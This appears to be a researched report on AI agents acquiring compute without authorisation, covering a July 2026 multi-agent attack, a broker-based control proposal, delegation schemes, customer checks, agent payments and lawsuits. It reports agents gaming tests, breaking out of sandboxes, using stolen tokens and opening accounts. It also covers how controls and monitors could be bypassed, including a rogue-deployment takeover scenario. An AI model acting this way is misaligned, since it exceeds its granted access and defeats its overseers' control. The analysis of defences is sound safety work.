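Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the July attack, sees it as a major warning, and perhaps the last clear one. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case involved one agent changing a test so that it would pass. The July agents worked in large teams on far more ambitious plans. Cotra's personal opinion was that the attack was more than halfway from those earlier cases to a full takeover by AI.

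Cotra fears that the next such jump could lead agents to maintain a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, but later ones might. At the end of August, Cotra expected leading agents to be able to establish such a deployment within about six months. They could then weaken the company's security and bring newer models into their group, which could gradually gain control of the company as it handed more of its work to AI.

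The "half the distance" estimate is hard to assess, because nobody has a scale for measuring progress towards a takeover. OpenAI can now stop a group like the July agents within 35 seconds of deciding to do so. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

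Cotra's scenario nevertheless shows a weakness in relying on a halt. Control Room stops model output if a person or a monitor orders it to, or if Control Room fails. A hidden group that had compromised the monitors might trigger neither condition, because Control Room would still be working and nobody would know there was anything to stop.

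## September 2026: a proposal to check each new resource before an agent may use it

In September 2026 Zhu and Wang proposed checking each new resource after a provider delivers it and before the agent can use it. A halt like OpenAI's comes later, after an agent has started something, and leaves that thing running. Under the proposal, a trusted program called a broker would sit between the agent and its providers. The broker would inspect what the provider had actually delivered and keep the resource's password or key, which the agent would never hold.

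### The gap between buying and using

Suppose a task allows an agent to spend $20 on one isolated server that can only read data. The agent places the order. Its account may create servers, the price is within budget, the payment goes through and the receipt matches the order. But the server comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. Every check on the purchase was correct, yet the agent now has far more power than its task allows. Zhu and Wang call this the activation gap.

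Zhu and Wang argue that better checks on the purchase cannot close the gap. Two orders can have identical paperwork even if one delivers a harmless server and the other a server with administrator rights. A program that checks only the paperwork must treat both orders alike, so it either allows the dangerous server or refuses the harmless one. To tell them apart, it needs to inspect the delivery or have a reliable upper limit on what the delivery could do. AWS's separate permission for passing a role to a server deals with one version of this problem. Zhu and Wang want a single rule that also covers accounts, API keys, paid services and sub-agents, whichever company supplies them.

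In the proposal's second example, a task is allowed only one active worker, but the agent gets four by signing up for a free service under four names. A budget limit would not detect this because the agent spends nothing. The proposed broker traces all four names to the same controller, activates one worker, and keeps the other three locked.

In the third example, an agent buys a credential and gets a refund, but the credential still works. With its budget restored, the agent buys another and holds two, although the limit is one. Zhu and Wang propose that a refund should change only the record of money spent. The first credential would keep counting towards the limit until the provider confirmed that nobody could use it any more. The agent's own report that it had deleted the credential would not be enough.

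### From order to use in six steps

The operator or another authorised party first signs a grant that sets out what the task may acquire and in what combinations. Each acquisition then goes through six steps.

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The agent, through the broker | The broker checks that the grant is still valid and covers this provider, purpose and kind of resource |
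| Reserve | The service that holds the money or quota | It sets aside what the order needs |
| Dispatch | The broker | It repeats the checks, saves the order and sends it with a key that stays the same if the broker has to resend it |
| Quarantine | The provider and the broker | The provider delivers, and the broker matches the receipt to the order and locks any credentials in a vault |
| Resolve | A program written for that provider | It reads the resource's real role, network access, expiry date and ability to create further resources |
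| Activate | A monitor | It checks that these powers fit the order, and that everything the task would then hold still fits the grant |

The $20 server passes the first four steps. At the fifth, the program finds the administrator's role, and at the sixth, the monitor refuses to activate the server. The company has paid for and received the server, but the agent cannot use it. Zhu and Wang record payment, delivery and permission to use separately so that one never implies another.

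If the monitor approves a resource, the agent receives a handle, a reference that works only through the broker. Each later use that the system protects needs a new single-use permit, which the broker checks again at the moment of use. The permit fails if the policy has changed or the grant has been withdrawn in the meantime.

When a provider doesn't answer, the broker marks the order as unresolved instead of assuming it failed. If the server appears an hour later, it goes into quarantine like any other. A resent order carries the same key, so a provider that supports such keys will not create a second server. If an agent places a new order instead, as the DN42 agent in effect did whenever it reapplied its template, a limit on the number of servers in use would keep the extra ones locked.

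For cloud servers, Zhu and Wang suggest that the provider create the machine switched off or cut off from the network, or that the broker keep it behind a gateway. A machine behind a gateway may still be running and costing money, and even one that is switched off may have disks that the provider charges for, so someone still has to delete any machine the monitor refuses.

### Why separate limits miss some combinations

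Zhu and Wang use a graph to represent the resources a task has acquired. Each resource is a point, and a link records what the agent used to get it. One link can join several inputs, such as a payment and an existing credential that together produced a new account. Before activating a new resource, the monitor adds it to the graph provisionally and tests the whole graph.

Suppose an agent may hold a key for reading sensitive records or a key for publishing to the internet, but never both, because together they would let it publish the records. Each key is on the approved list and within any limit on price or number. Separate limits of one reading key and one publishing key would allow the pair. A limit of one key across the two kinds would prevent this, but that is already a rule about the combination, which somebody has to think of.

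The rules must be downward closed, which means that if a collection of resources is acceptable, any smaller or weaker version of it is too. This lets the monitor check one addition at a time. If the full collection is forbidden, some addition must be the first to break a rule, and the monitor stops the agent there, whatever order the agent chose. This requirement excludes some sensible rules. For example, "every server must have a monitoring program" is not downward closed, because removing the program would turn an acceptable collection into a forbidden one. An operator would have to enforce that rule elsewhere, for instance by making the program part of the definition of an acceptable server.

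Splitting an order does not help the agent either. The monitor counts together all grants that have the same issuer, controller and policy version. If an operator issues two grants that each allow one worker in total, the agent still gets only one worker. This depends on knowing who controls each account, so the broker refuses any order if it cannot identify the controller.

### What the proofs promise, and on what conditions

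Zhu and Wang prove eight safety properties. Paying for a resource, receiving it or inspecting it never makes it usable, and every usable resource traces back to a current grant. The resources in use never break the combined rules, even if the agent splits its orders. A crash or a repeated message cannot turn one delivery into two usable resources, and a refund does not free a place under a limit. Once the operator changes the policy, old permits and handles stop working. The broker accepts a protected action only if the resource is approved for it at that moment.

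The proofs depend on eleven assumptions. Providers must report truthfully what they delivered, and the program that reads their reports must not miss any power. The policy must express what its writers intended, and the broker must not be compromised. Most importantly, every acquisition and every protected use must pass through the broker.

Under that last assumption, Zhu and Wang exclude general shell commands, direct network access, direct control of the container software and any MCP server that the operator has not registered. But most coding agents work through a shell. The calls that the Codex session's scripts made in July would not have reached a broker, nor would the actions that OpenAI's test agents took with other people's accounts. The proposal mainly covers one of the first section's routes to new compute, in which an agent has permission to acquire something.

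Zhu and Wang state these limits, and an operator can close the other routes by blocking the agent's network access to everything except the broker and keeping keys out of its reach. But then the network block provides much of the containment, and the broker adds control over what passes through the one remaining route.

The same condition determines whether the proposal provides a way to stop descendants. Withdrawing a grant disables the handle of every resource that traces back to it. This would make the forgotten price feed's calls to the paid model fail if they went through the broker, but the function in the example held its own key, so it would carry on.

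The proposal also has a mathematical reason for covering only listed kinds of resources. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in 1976 that no general procedure can decide, for every possible system of permissions, whether somebody could eventually obtain a given right. Zhu and Wang's proposal avoids this problem by requiring a finite list of ways to acquire resources, each with a known limit on its result, and refusing anything not on the list.

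### Tests with prepared cases

The main test had 60 prepared cases covering paid services, API quotas, computing environments, credentials and sub-agents. Each kind had four harmless cases and eight unsafe ones, such as a delivered resource more powerful than the one ordered, a purchase split between aliases, or a policy change just before use. The software accepted all 20 harmless cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, 25 at activation, five at delivery and ten at the point of use. A separately written checker agreed on every case and caught all 89 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately altered.

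Zhu and Wang also ran six simpler checks, each of which saw only part of the information, such as the price or the scope of the agent's access token. All six accepted all 60 cases, because the cases were built so that the visible information would always be in order. The result illustrates the activation gap but, as they acknowledge, is not an estimate of how often real payment or permission systems miss something.

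Another test came closer to real use. It took the components that Codex and Google's Gemini command-line agent use to call tools, and passed their calls through the broker to real containers on one computer. It covered nine cases for each agent, 18 in all, of which two were harmless and 16 unsafe. Both harmless cases ran to completion. None of the unsafe cases led to an unauthorised start. Six stopped before a container existed, and eight stopped after the broker had created a container but before it started. In the other two, the container started once with permission, and the broker refused an attempt to reuse the approval.

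The test involved no AI model, cloud account, payment or outside provider. A fixed script supplied the calls, and the containers had no network access, so nothing in the test was looking for a way around the broker. The test is good evidence that the software does what its designers intended in the situations they anticipated, but a capable agent would try situations they had not anticipated.

The broker would be an obvious target because it would hold the credentials for everything the agents had acquired. OpenAI's agents broke into Artifactory, which was also a shared service with connections they lacked. The proofs assume that the broker stays secure, and the tests did not include attempts to break into it.

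Zhu and Wang work at Accentrust, which also maintains the specification in *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which governs how agents get access to software tools. The company may gain if others adopt this kind of control. The affiliation does not affect the proofs, which anyone can check. But Zhu and Wang designed both the system and its test cases, so an attack by an outside team would be much more informative than another set of prepared cases.

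### Other proposals for limiting delegated authority

Most published schemes address the narrower problem of how much authority a parent agent hands to a sub-agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how this goes wrong when the parent passes on a shortened version of the user's request and the sub-agent acts with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. A sub-agent meant only to summarise documents may end up with permission to change them.

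An early proposal, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), would let a website verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent represents, and what that person has allowed the agent to do. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat delegation more broadly, as a transfer of responsibility and accountability as well as authority. They suggest tokens that a holder can restrict further before passing them on.

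In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) turned a similar idea into working software. The first signed block of a token sets permissions, a budget, an expiry date and a maximum number of delegations. Each agent that delegates adds its own signed block, which can narrow the permissions but not widen them. A sub-agent created for a single job can use an identity based on its own cryptographic key, so nobody has to register it first. In Prakash's tests, the software rejected all 600 attempted attacks. In a run with real agents, it added 2.35 milliseconds, less than a thousandth of the total time.

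*AgentCap* (2026) uses a similar chain and rechecks every link each time, including whether anyone has revoked it. It also sets which types of agent may delegate to which others and how deep the chain may go. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats each delegation as a contract that may carry conditions, such as use only within the EU.

Even when each token is narrowed, separate allowances can still add up across a tree of agents. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) propose a shared purchase record, where an agent checks that the task may still buy an item and reserves it in one indivisible step. Retries cause the same problem because, after a timeout, an ordinary program resends the same request, but an agent may try a different shop, and nothing then marks the second purchase as a repeat. Zhu and Wang's combined count would keep the second item locked, but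 the agent would still have bought it unless the reserve step also counted items.

The proposal most like Zhu and Wang's is *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026). It narrows authority at each delegation, sets limits on things like computing cost and irreversible actions, and blocks forbidden combinations of actions by keeping a history of the session outside the model. For instance, an agent that has read confidential files can no longer send email outside the company. Muruaga tested this by inserting an attacker's command directly into the agent's work, as if the attacker already controlled the model. Between 75% and 100% of attempts to send data out succeeded without the defence, depending on the simulated workplace, and none succeeded with it.

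That success depended on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list in another test, data theft rose from zero to 39.9% of attempts. Zhu and Wang did not test an incomplete policy, but their combination rules have the same weakness. An attack split across two sessions also gets past Muruaga's system, because each session has its own history. Zhu and Wang's shared graph should handle split attacks better when the danger lies in what an agent holds, but it keeps no comparable history of what the agent has read.

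*The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's proposal from the network company Cloudflare, is stricter. An operator sets the most a task may do before it begins, and that authority can only shrink afterwards. For example, a finance agent might lose its connection to outside suppliers once it has read the company's ledgers. If it needs more authority, somebody must approve a new task. Silverlock would enforce these limits in the network as well as in the agent's software, so that they also cover processes the agent has started, including the shell commands that Zhu and Wang exclude. Silverlock presents a design but no test results.

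These schemes mostly judge an action by the request and what came before it, whereas Zhu and Wang also inspect the result. Zhou and Zhang suggest another way to anticipate a result, by giving each tool a description of everything it might do. An accurate description would provide the guarantee that Zhu and Wang's argument calls for. But if somebody changes the tool without updating the description, the description becomes wrong. Inspecting what is actually delivered avoids this problem.

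### Delay, provider cooperation and blocked work

Delay looks like the smallest drawback. Zhu and Wang's software took about two milliseconds to process a complete case at the median and 3.6 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. That excludes network traffic, saving records to disk and the provider's own work, which would take most of the time in practice. The broker must query the provider at least twice for each new resource, once to inspect it and again just before activation.

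Agents in large groups might wait longer for permits. Every activation changes the version number of the shared graph, which cancels any permits that the broker has prepared but not yet used. This hardly matters for one agent, but with hundreds acquiring resources under one controller, the broker might have to redo many permits. Zhu and Wang did not measure performance under that load.

Getting providers to cooperate is a bigger obstacle. Zhu and Wang examined 32 public records and specifications for 39 facts that the monitor needs, such as who controls a resource and whether it can create others. Of the 1,248 possible entries, 1,230 were unavailable. The audit covered protocols for agent payments, shopping, communication and tool use, along with RepliBench, which would not be expected to supply such facts. Without RepliBench, at least 98% of the entries would still be unavailable. The audit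 did not include cloud providers' own interfaces. Cloud servers should be easier to check, because a provider such as AWS can report a server's role and network settings directly.

The broker refuses or locks away whatever it cannot identify, so missing information blocks work. The proofs guarantee only that nothing unsafe becomes usable, and a broker that refused every order would meet that guarantee. The 20 harmless cases do not show how much legitimate work would get through, because they included all the information the monitor needed.

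Muruaga's results give some idea of how much such checks might reduce task completion, though they come from a different system. Across 949 pairings of an ordinary task with an attempted attack, agents completed 8.6 percentage points fewer tasks when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions, and 13.9 points fewer when the system refused them. Silverlock also expects broad restrictions to block some harmless work. Zhu and Wang's exclusion of the shell could prevent a coding agent from completing even more tasks than these restrictions would, unless the operator keeps the shell and confines it with a network block.

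A restricted role and a quota make most of the proposed system unnecessary for a single agent renting servers in its own AWS account. A broker is more useful when agents acquire accounts, keys and services from many companies, each with its own permissions. But the audit found almost none of the information the broker would need about those resources.

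## Identity checks, agent payments and liability: limits set by providers and law

Zhu and Wang's broker needs to identify who controls each resource, but it could rarely do so. A cloud provider could do this by verifying its customers' identities, as banks do. This check would apply to every agent that tried to open a new account, even if the agent's operator had set no limits.

### Customer checks at cloud providers

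"Know your customer" (KYC) rules require banks to verify their customers. In May 2023, Microsoft suggested that companies deploying powerful AI models should also know who their customers are. That October, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim set out a fuller scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Cloud providers would check only customers who wanted enough advanced chips to train a leading model. This would help governments find secret training runs, but an agent renting one small server would fall far below the threshold.

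On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require US cloud infrastructure providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes, according to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Providers would collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number and means of payment, then verify the customer's identity. The department could also restrict access for foreign customers involved in malicious cyber activity.

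Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that a provider would also have to report any transaction with a foreign customer that it knew could result in the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks. A provider aware of a high probability of this outcome would count as knowing, even if it avoided confirming it.

The rule has not made much visible progress. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) describes how it was written to carry out two presidential orders, from January 2021 and October 2023. President Trump revoked the second in January 2025, which removed the original basis for the training reports but not for the identity checks. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on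 a copy from March 2025. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department still intends to finish it.

### What a check would catch

An identity check is most useful against an agent that needs a new account. In one of the Anthropic test incidents disclosed in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a package on PyPI, the public store for Python software. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the model needed an email address to open an account there, and a phone number to get the email address. Claude tried and failed to get money for a number, then found a free email provider and completed the registration. The package was online for about an hour and ran on fifteen computers whose owners had nothing to do with the test.

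The demand for a phone number slowed Claude down, but it only had to find a company that asked for less. A check at one provider therefore does little to stop an agent unless competitors require it too, which is the main argument for requiring the check by law.

Most of the agents in the 2026 incidents did not need a new account, though.

| Case | Account the provider saw | Would checking the customer's identity have stopped it? |
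|---|---|---|
| DN42 scan, May | The operator's AWS account | No, the operator was a paying customer |
| Codex scripts, July | The developer's OpenAI account | No, for the same reason |
| Hugging Face relays, May | Two users' accounts | No, the agents had the users' tokens |
| Modal container, July | A Modal customer's account | No, the customer's application let anyone run code |
| PyPI package | A new account that Claude opened | Probably, if PyPI had required proof of identity |

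Stolen access is the biggest gap in identity checks, because providers check identity when someone opens an account, and a thief gains access after that. Repeating the check at unusual moments, such as the first purchase of a large server, would help somewhat, but it would also interrupt legitimate agents, which can't present identity documents.

The proposed US rule has further gaps. It concerns foreign customers, so it would not apply to an agent working for an American company. A provider that sells capacity in bulk to a reseller may see only the reseller's name. The rule would require foreign resellers of US services to check their own customers, but it would not cover a foreign company that rents out its own machines.

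The January 2021 order's definition of cloud infrastructure includes free and trial offers, but only where customers can run software they choose. A free trial server would count, but the free AI model that Claude Opus 4.6 found online when its account ran out of credits probably would not, because users could only send it questions.

An identity check that cannot prevent an agent from getting compute can still give investigators a name. In the DN42 case, that would have been the right person to call, but for the Hugging Face relays, it would have been someone whose token the agents had taken.

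### Two ways for an agent to pay

An agent with a card number can buy anything the card allows, and the seller cannot tell what the cardholder agreed to. Newer payment protocols try to fix this. Google announced one of them, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. Suppose a user wants a month of web hosting for at most $30 and will be away when the agent buys it. In the original design, the purchase goes roughly as follows:

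1. The user signs an intent mandate, which sets out what the agent may buy, the highest price and when the permission expires.
2. The agent finds a suitable host. The host prepares an order with the exact price and signs it, which commits it to that offer.
3. The agent accepts the order under the intent mandate. The host can insist that the user confirm first. A user who is present signs the exact order instead.
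4. A separate payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent is involved and whether the user was present.
5. The bank approves or refuses the payment, and the signed records remain as evidence if anyone disputes it.

The American cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched x402 in May 2025 for small payments between programs. Its name comes from code 402, "Payment Required", which the designers of the web's main protocol reserved decades ago and hardly anyone used. The exchange is much shorter:

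1. The agent requests a paid service.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price, and the digital currency and address it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet software signs a single-use authorisation for that amount, and the agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. The server, or a payment company working for it, checks the authorisation and collects the money.
5. The server provides the service.

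With x402, an agent does not need an account with the seller. This is convenient for buying one web page or one answer from a model, but it makes identity checks harder because the seller may know only the customer's wallet address. A wallet that nobody refills still puts a hard cap on spending, like any other prepaid balance.

AP2 gives much better evidence of who agreed to what. In a dispute like the DN42 operator's, a signed limit would show whether the agent had exceeded its instructions. But a mandate doesn't close Zhu and Wang's activation gap, because it covers the purchase, not the powers of what is bought. Fixed prices also suit cloud services poorly, since customers often pay little or nothing at sign-up and are billed for usage later.

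Neither protocol can control spending that doesn't go through it. The Codex scripts used a key for an account that already had a card on file, so the agent never made a purchase it could have been asked to sign for.

### Agents that open their own hosting accounts

In 2023 agents often failed at sign-up forms, and in 2025 they still struggled with some providers' identity checks. Some companies are now removing these obstacles. On 30 April 2026 the network company Cloudflare (2026) announced that agents could open accounts with it, start paid subscriptions, register web addresses and put applications online. It designed the system with the payments company Stripe, which offers it as Stripe Projects. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* (2026) reported that the system was in open beta.

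The user first signs in to Stripe and starts a project. The agent then asks for a catalogue of services and picks one. Stripe vouches for the user's identity. If the user's email address already has a Cloudflare account, the user has to grant the agent access to it. Otherwise, Cloudflare creates one. Stripe also sends Cloudflare a payment token, which lets Cloudflare charge the user without the agent seeing the card number. Cloudflare then returns a credential that the agent can use to put its application online.

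Cloudflare is one of more than 60 providers whose services agents can obtain this way, according to Stripe. The catalogue also includes Browserbase, which runs web browsers in the cloud, the database company Chroma, and AgentMail, which provides email accounts for agents. An agent like the one that had trouble getting an email address for PyPI could now get an address with a single command, if its user had signed in.

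Supporters say this removes pointless chores. Cloudflare's engineers argue that coding agents are already good at building software, but people have had to arrange the account, payment method and key needed to put it online by hand. A user who has never heard of Cloudflare can now ask for a website and get one. Other companies with signed-in users can also fill Stripe's role, so a coding-agent company could offer hosting without sending its customers through several sign-up pages.

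The system may also improve safety, because an agent that can get an account in its user's name has less reason to look for somebody else's key. The new account has a known owner and keeps the project separate, like the dedicated account in the AWS set-up described earlier.

Cloudflare says a person must accept its terms of service and can be asked to approve other steps, and that the agent prompts the user to add a payment method if there is none. It also says Stripe limits the agent's spending to $100 a month with any one provider by default.

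The default limit of $100 a month is sensible for a single provider, but, as with separate budgets for sub-agents, the total grows with each one added. With 60 providers, the limits add up to $6,000 a month, nearly as much as the DN42 operator's reported bill. Few projects would need so many services, but a limit on the whole project would prevent this. For users who raise the limit, Cloudflare suggests only budget alerts. The limit also does little to restrict cheap resources, since $100 would keep a small server running all month.

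The handling of credentials is more worrying. Stripe's tool automatically copies them into the project's .env file, the same kind of file where the Codex session found the key it used. This time the credentials belong to the project, so the agent is meant to have them, but every other agent and program that can read the folder will have them too.

Much also depends on how well Stripe, or any company in its place, verifies the user's identity. Cloudflare's announcement describes checking that someone has signed in but does not mention checking identity documents. A thief with access to the user's Stripe session could therefore open new accounts in the user's name at dozens of companies. The announcement also does not mention an expiry date for what the agent creates.

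### Identifiers and a responsible person

A provider that knows its customer may still not know that an agent is using the account. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed giving agents identifiers, so that a website or service could recognise when it was dealing with an agent and which one. They also proposed real-time monitoring and activity logs. For agents that people run themselves, without a large developer in charge, they suggested that compute providers might make these measures a condition of service.

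*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and others, 2025) discusses tying an agent's actions to the legal identity of a person or company. A provider could then contact that person or company when a server behaved strangely, and a court would know whom to hold responsible. Stripe Projects has a simple version of this link, because every account traces back to a signed-in user.

An identifier mainly helps with agents whose operators want to cooperate. An agent that uses a stolen token has no reason to identify itself. Providers could refuse every request that lacks a valid identifier, but they would then have to issue identifiers to ordinary programs too, because agents could pass for any program that was exempt. Naming a responsible person also does little for containment unless that person reads the messages they are sent and has the authority and means to shut down the agent's resources.

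### Shutting down agents that nobody is watching

Providers already act against abuse they learn about, as Modal did in July. The proposed US rule on customer identification would not require them to go further by finding and stopping unattended agents.

Such a duty would be hard to carry out because a forgotten program like the price feed looks much the same to a provider as a supervised one. A provider could look for signs such as repeated calls to an AI model, but customer-service chatbots make those too. Searching customers' servers for AI agents would also raise serious privacy concerns.

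Making agents' resources expire would be simpler. In *We Need to Control AI Agents Now*, published in The Atlantic in 2024, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain argued for standard ways of winding agents down, such as limits on how long they may act unless a person renews them. A cloud provider could apply this to any account an agent opens. It might email the responsible person every 30 days, pause the account if nobody answered and delete its contents only much later. Some people would lose a service they wanted because they missed an email, so the pause would have to be easy to reverse. This would be a fairly easy way to deal with forgotten resources, but a deceptive agent with access to its user's inbox could answer the email itself.

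The Institute for Security and Technology lists behaviours that would suggest a loss of control over AI, including deception, manipulation and unauthorised resource acquisition, and calls documented examples "indications". It uses a scale from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a fundamental failure of the mechanisms that control AI. The institute rated the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute as Level 2 because they had spread from tests to live systems and all involved unauthorised resource acquisition.

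The institute uses the term broadly enough that an agent that reaches the internet from a closed sandbox has acquired a resource, even if it never starts a server. That makes the category useful as an early warning, since an agent usually needs a connection before it can get compute elsewhere. But the category would not include the DN42 agent, whose operator had given it full access to AWS. The institute calls for continuous monitoring of agents and asks what companies should have to disclose, but it does not propose a threshold at which a provider must act.

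### California's suit against OpenAI

Legal action in late 2026 has focused on what agents did to other organisations and has dealt only indirectly with the compute they used. California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and calling it a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI's model testing was flawed and lacked proper oversight (Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, 2026).

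Attorney General Rob Bonta said the attack was one of 80 known incidents. He said no one could "pass off the blame to machines" and that the people who create and operate them must accept responsibility. OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer.

The suit concerns the harm and the decisions that led to it, not whether an agent may hold a server or an account. A ruling could still affect self-provisioned compute, because a court that finds a public nuisance can order the defendant to end it. For OpenAI, that might mean stricter containment during tests. The case would be much harder to extend to an agent that overspent on its own operator's account, because the public would have suffered no obvious harm.

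### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission's AI Office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their agents' intrusions, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes that report, adds that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. In early December the Commission was assessing their replies. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

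Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased model, which favours OpenAI. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, so the exemption is harder to apply to them. It is also debatable whether a test counts as real-world testing when the agents break out of it by themselves.

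If the Act does apply, it is more relevant to self-provisioned compute than the California suit is, because regulators can ask how a company secures and monitors its models without waiting for someone to suffer a loss. But the duties fall on the company that provides the model, and do not require a cloud provider to check who is renting a server or an operator to track what an agent has started.

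A fine would not compensate the victims either. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gap this left with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, including who pays for harm during testing. The EU's new product-liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under them, so a company whose servers an agent had misused would have to rely on national law.

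### The SAFE AI Act and other liability proposals

US Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, has written a model bill for US states under which victims of a catastrophe caused by a frontier model would not have to prove negligence. Neither proposal targets the compute itself, and the model bill would not help someone whose account an agent used to run a small relay, because that would not count as a catastrophe.

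The most ambitious federal proposal is the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced an outline on 19 November with safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but did not mention liability. A discussion draft followed, which would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

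That wording would probably cover an agent that breaks into another company's cluster or deploys a relay from a stranger's account. If the final text counts unauthorised use as harm in itself, the victim might not need to show much damage. The draft would probably not help the DN42 operator or the Codex user, because those agents spent their own operators' money and no third party was involved. It also would not cover a harmless server that an agent started without anyone's knowledge.

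Other parts of the draft would apply earlier. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before the companies used them internally, and could presumably test whether a model tries to acquire resources. Regulators could also limit the growth of a model's capabilities or the inputs to its development, including computing power. A limit on computing power would cover what a developer uses to build models, not what an agent later rents.

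The draft bill has one Republican sponsor and is far from becoming law. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, or around July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.
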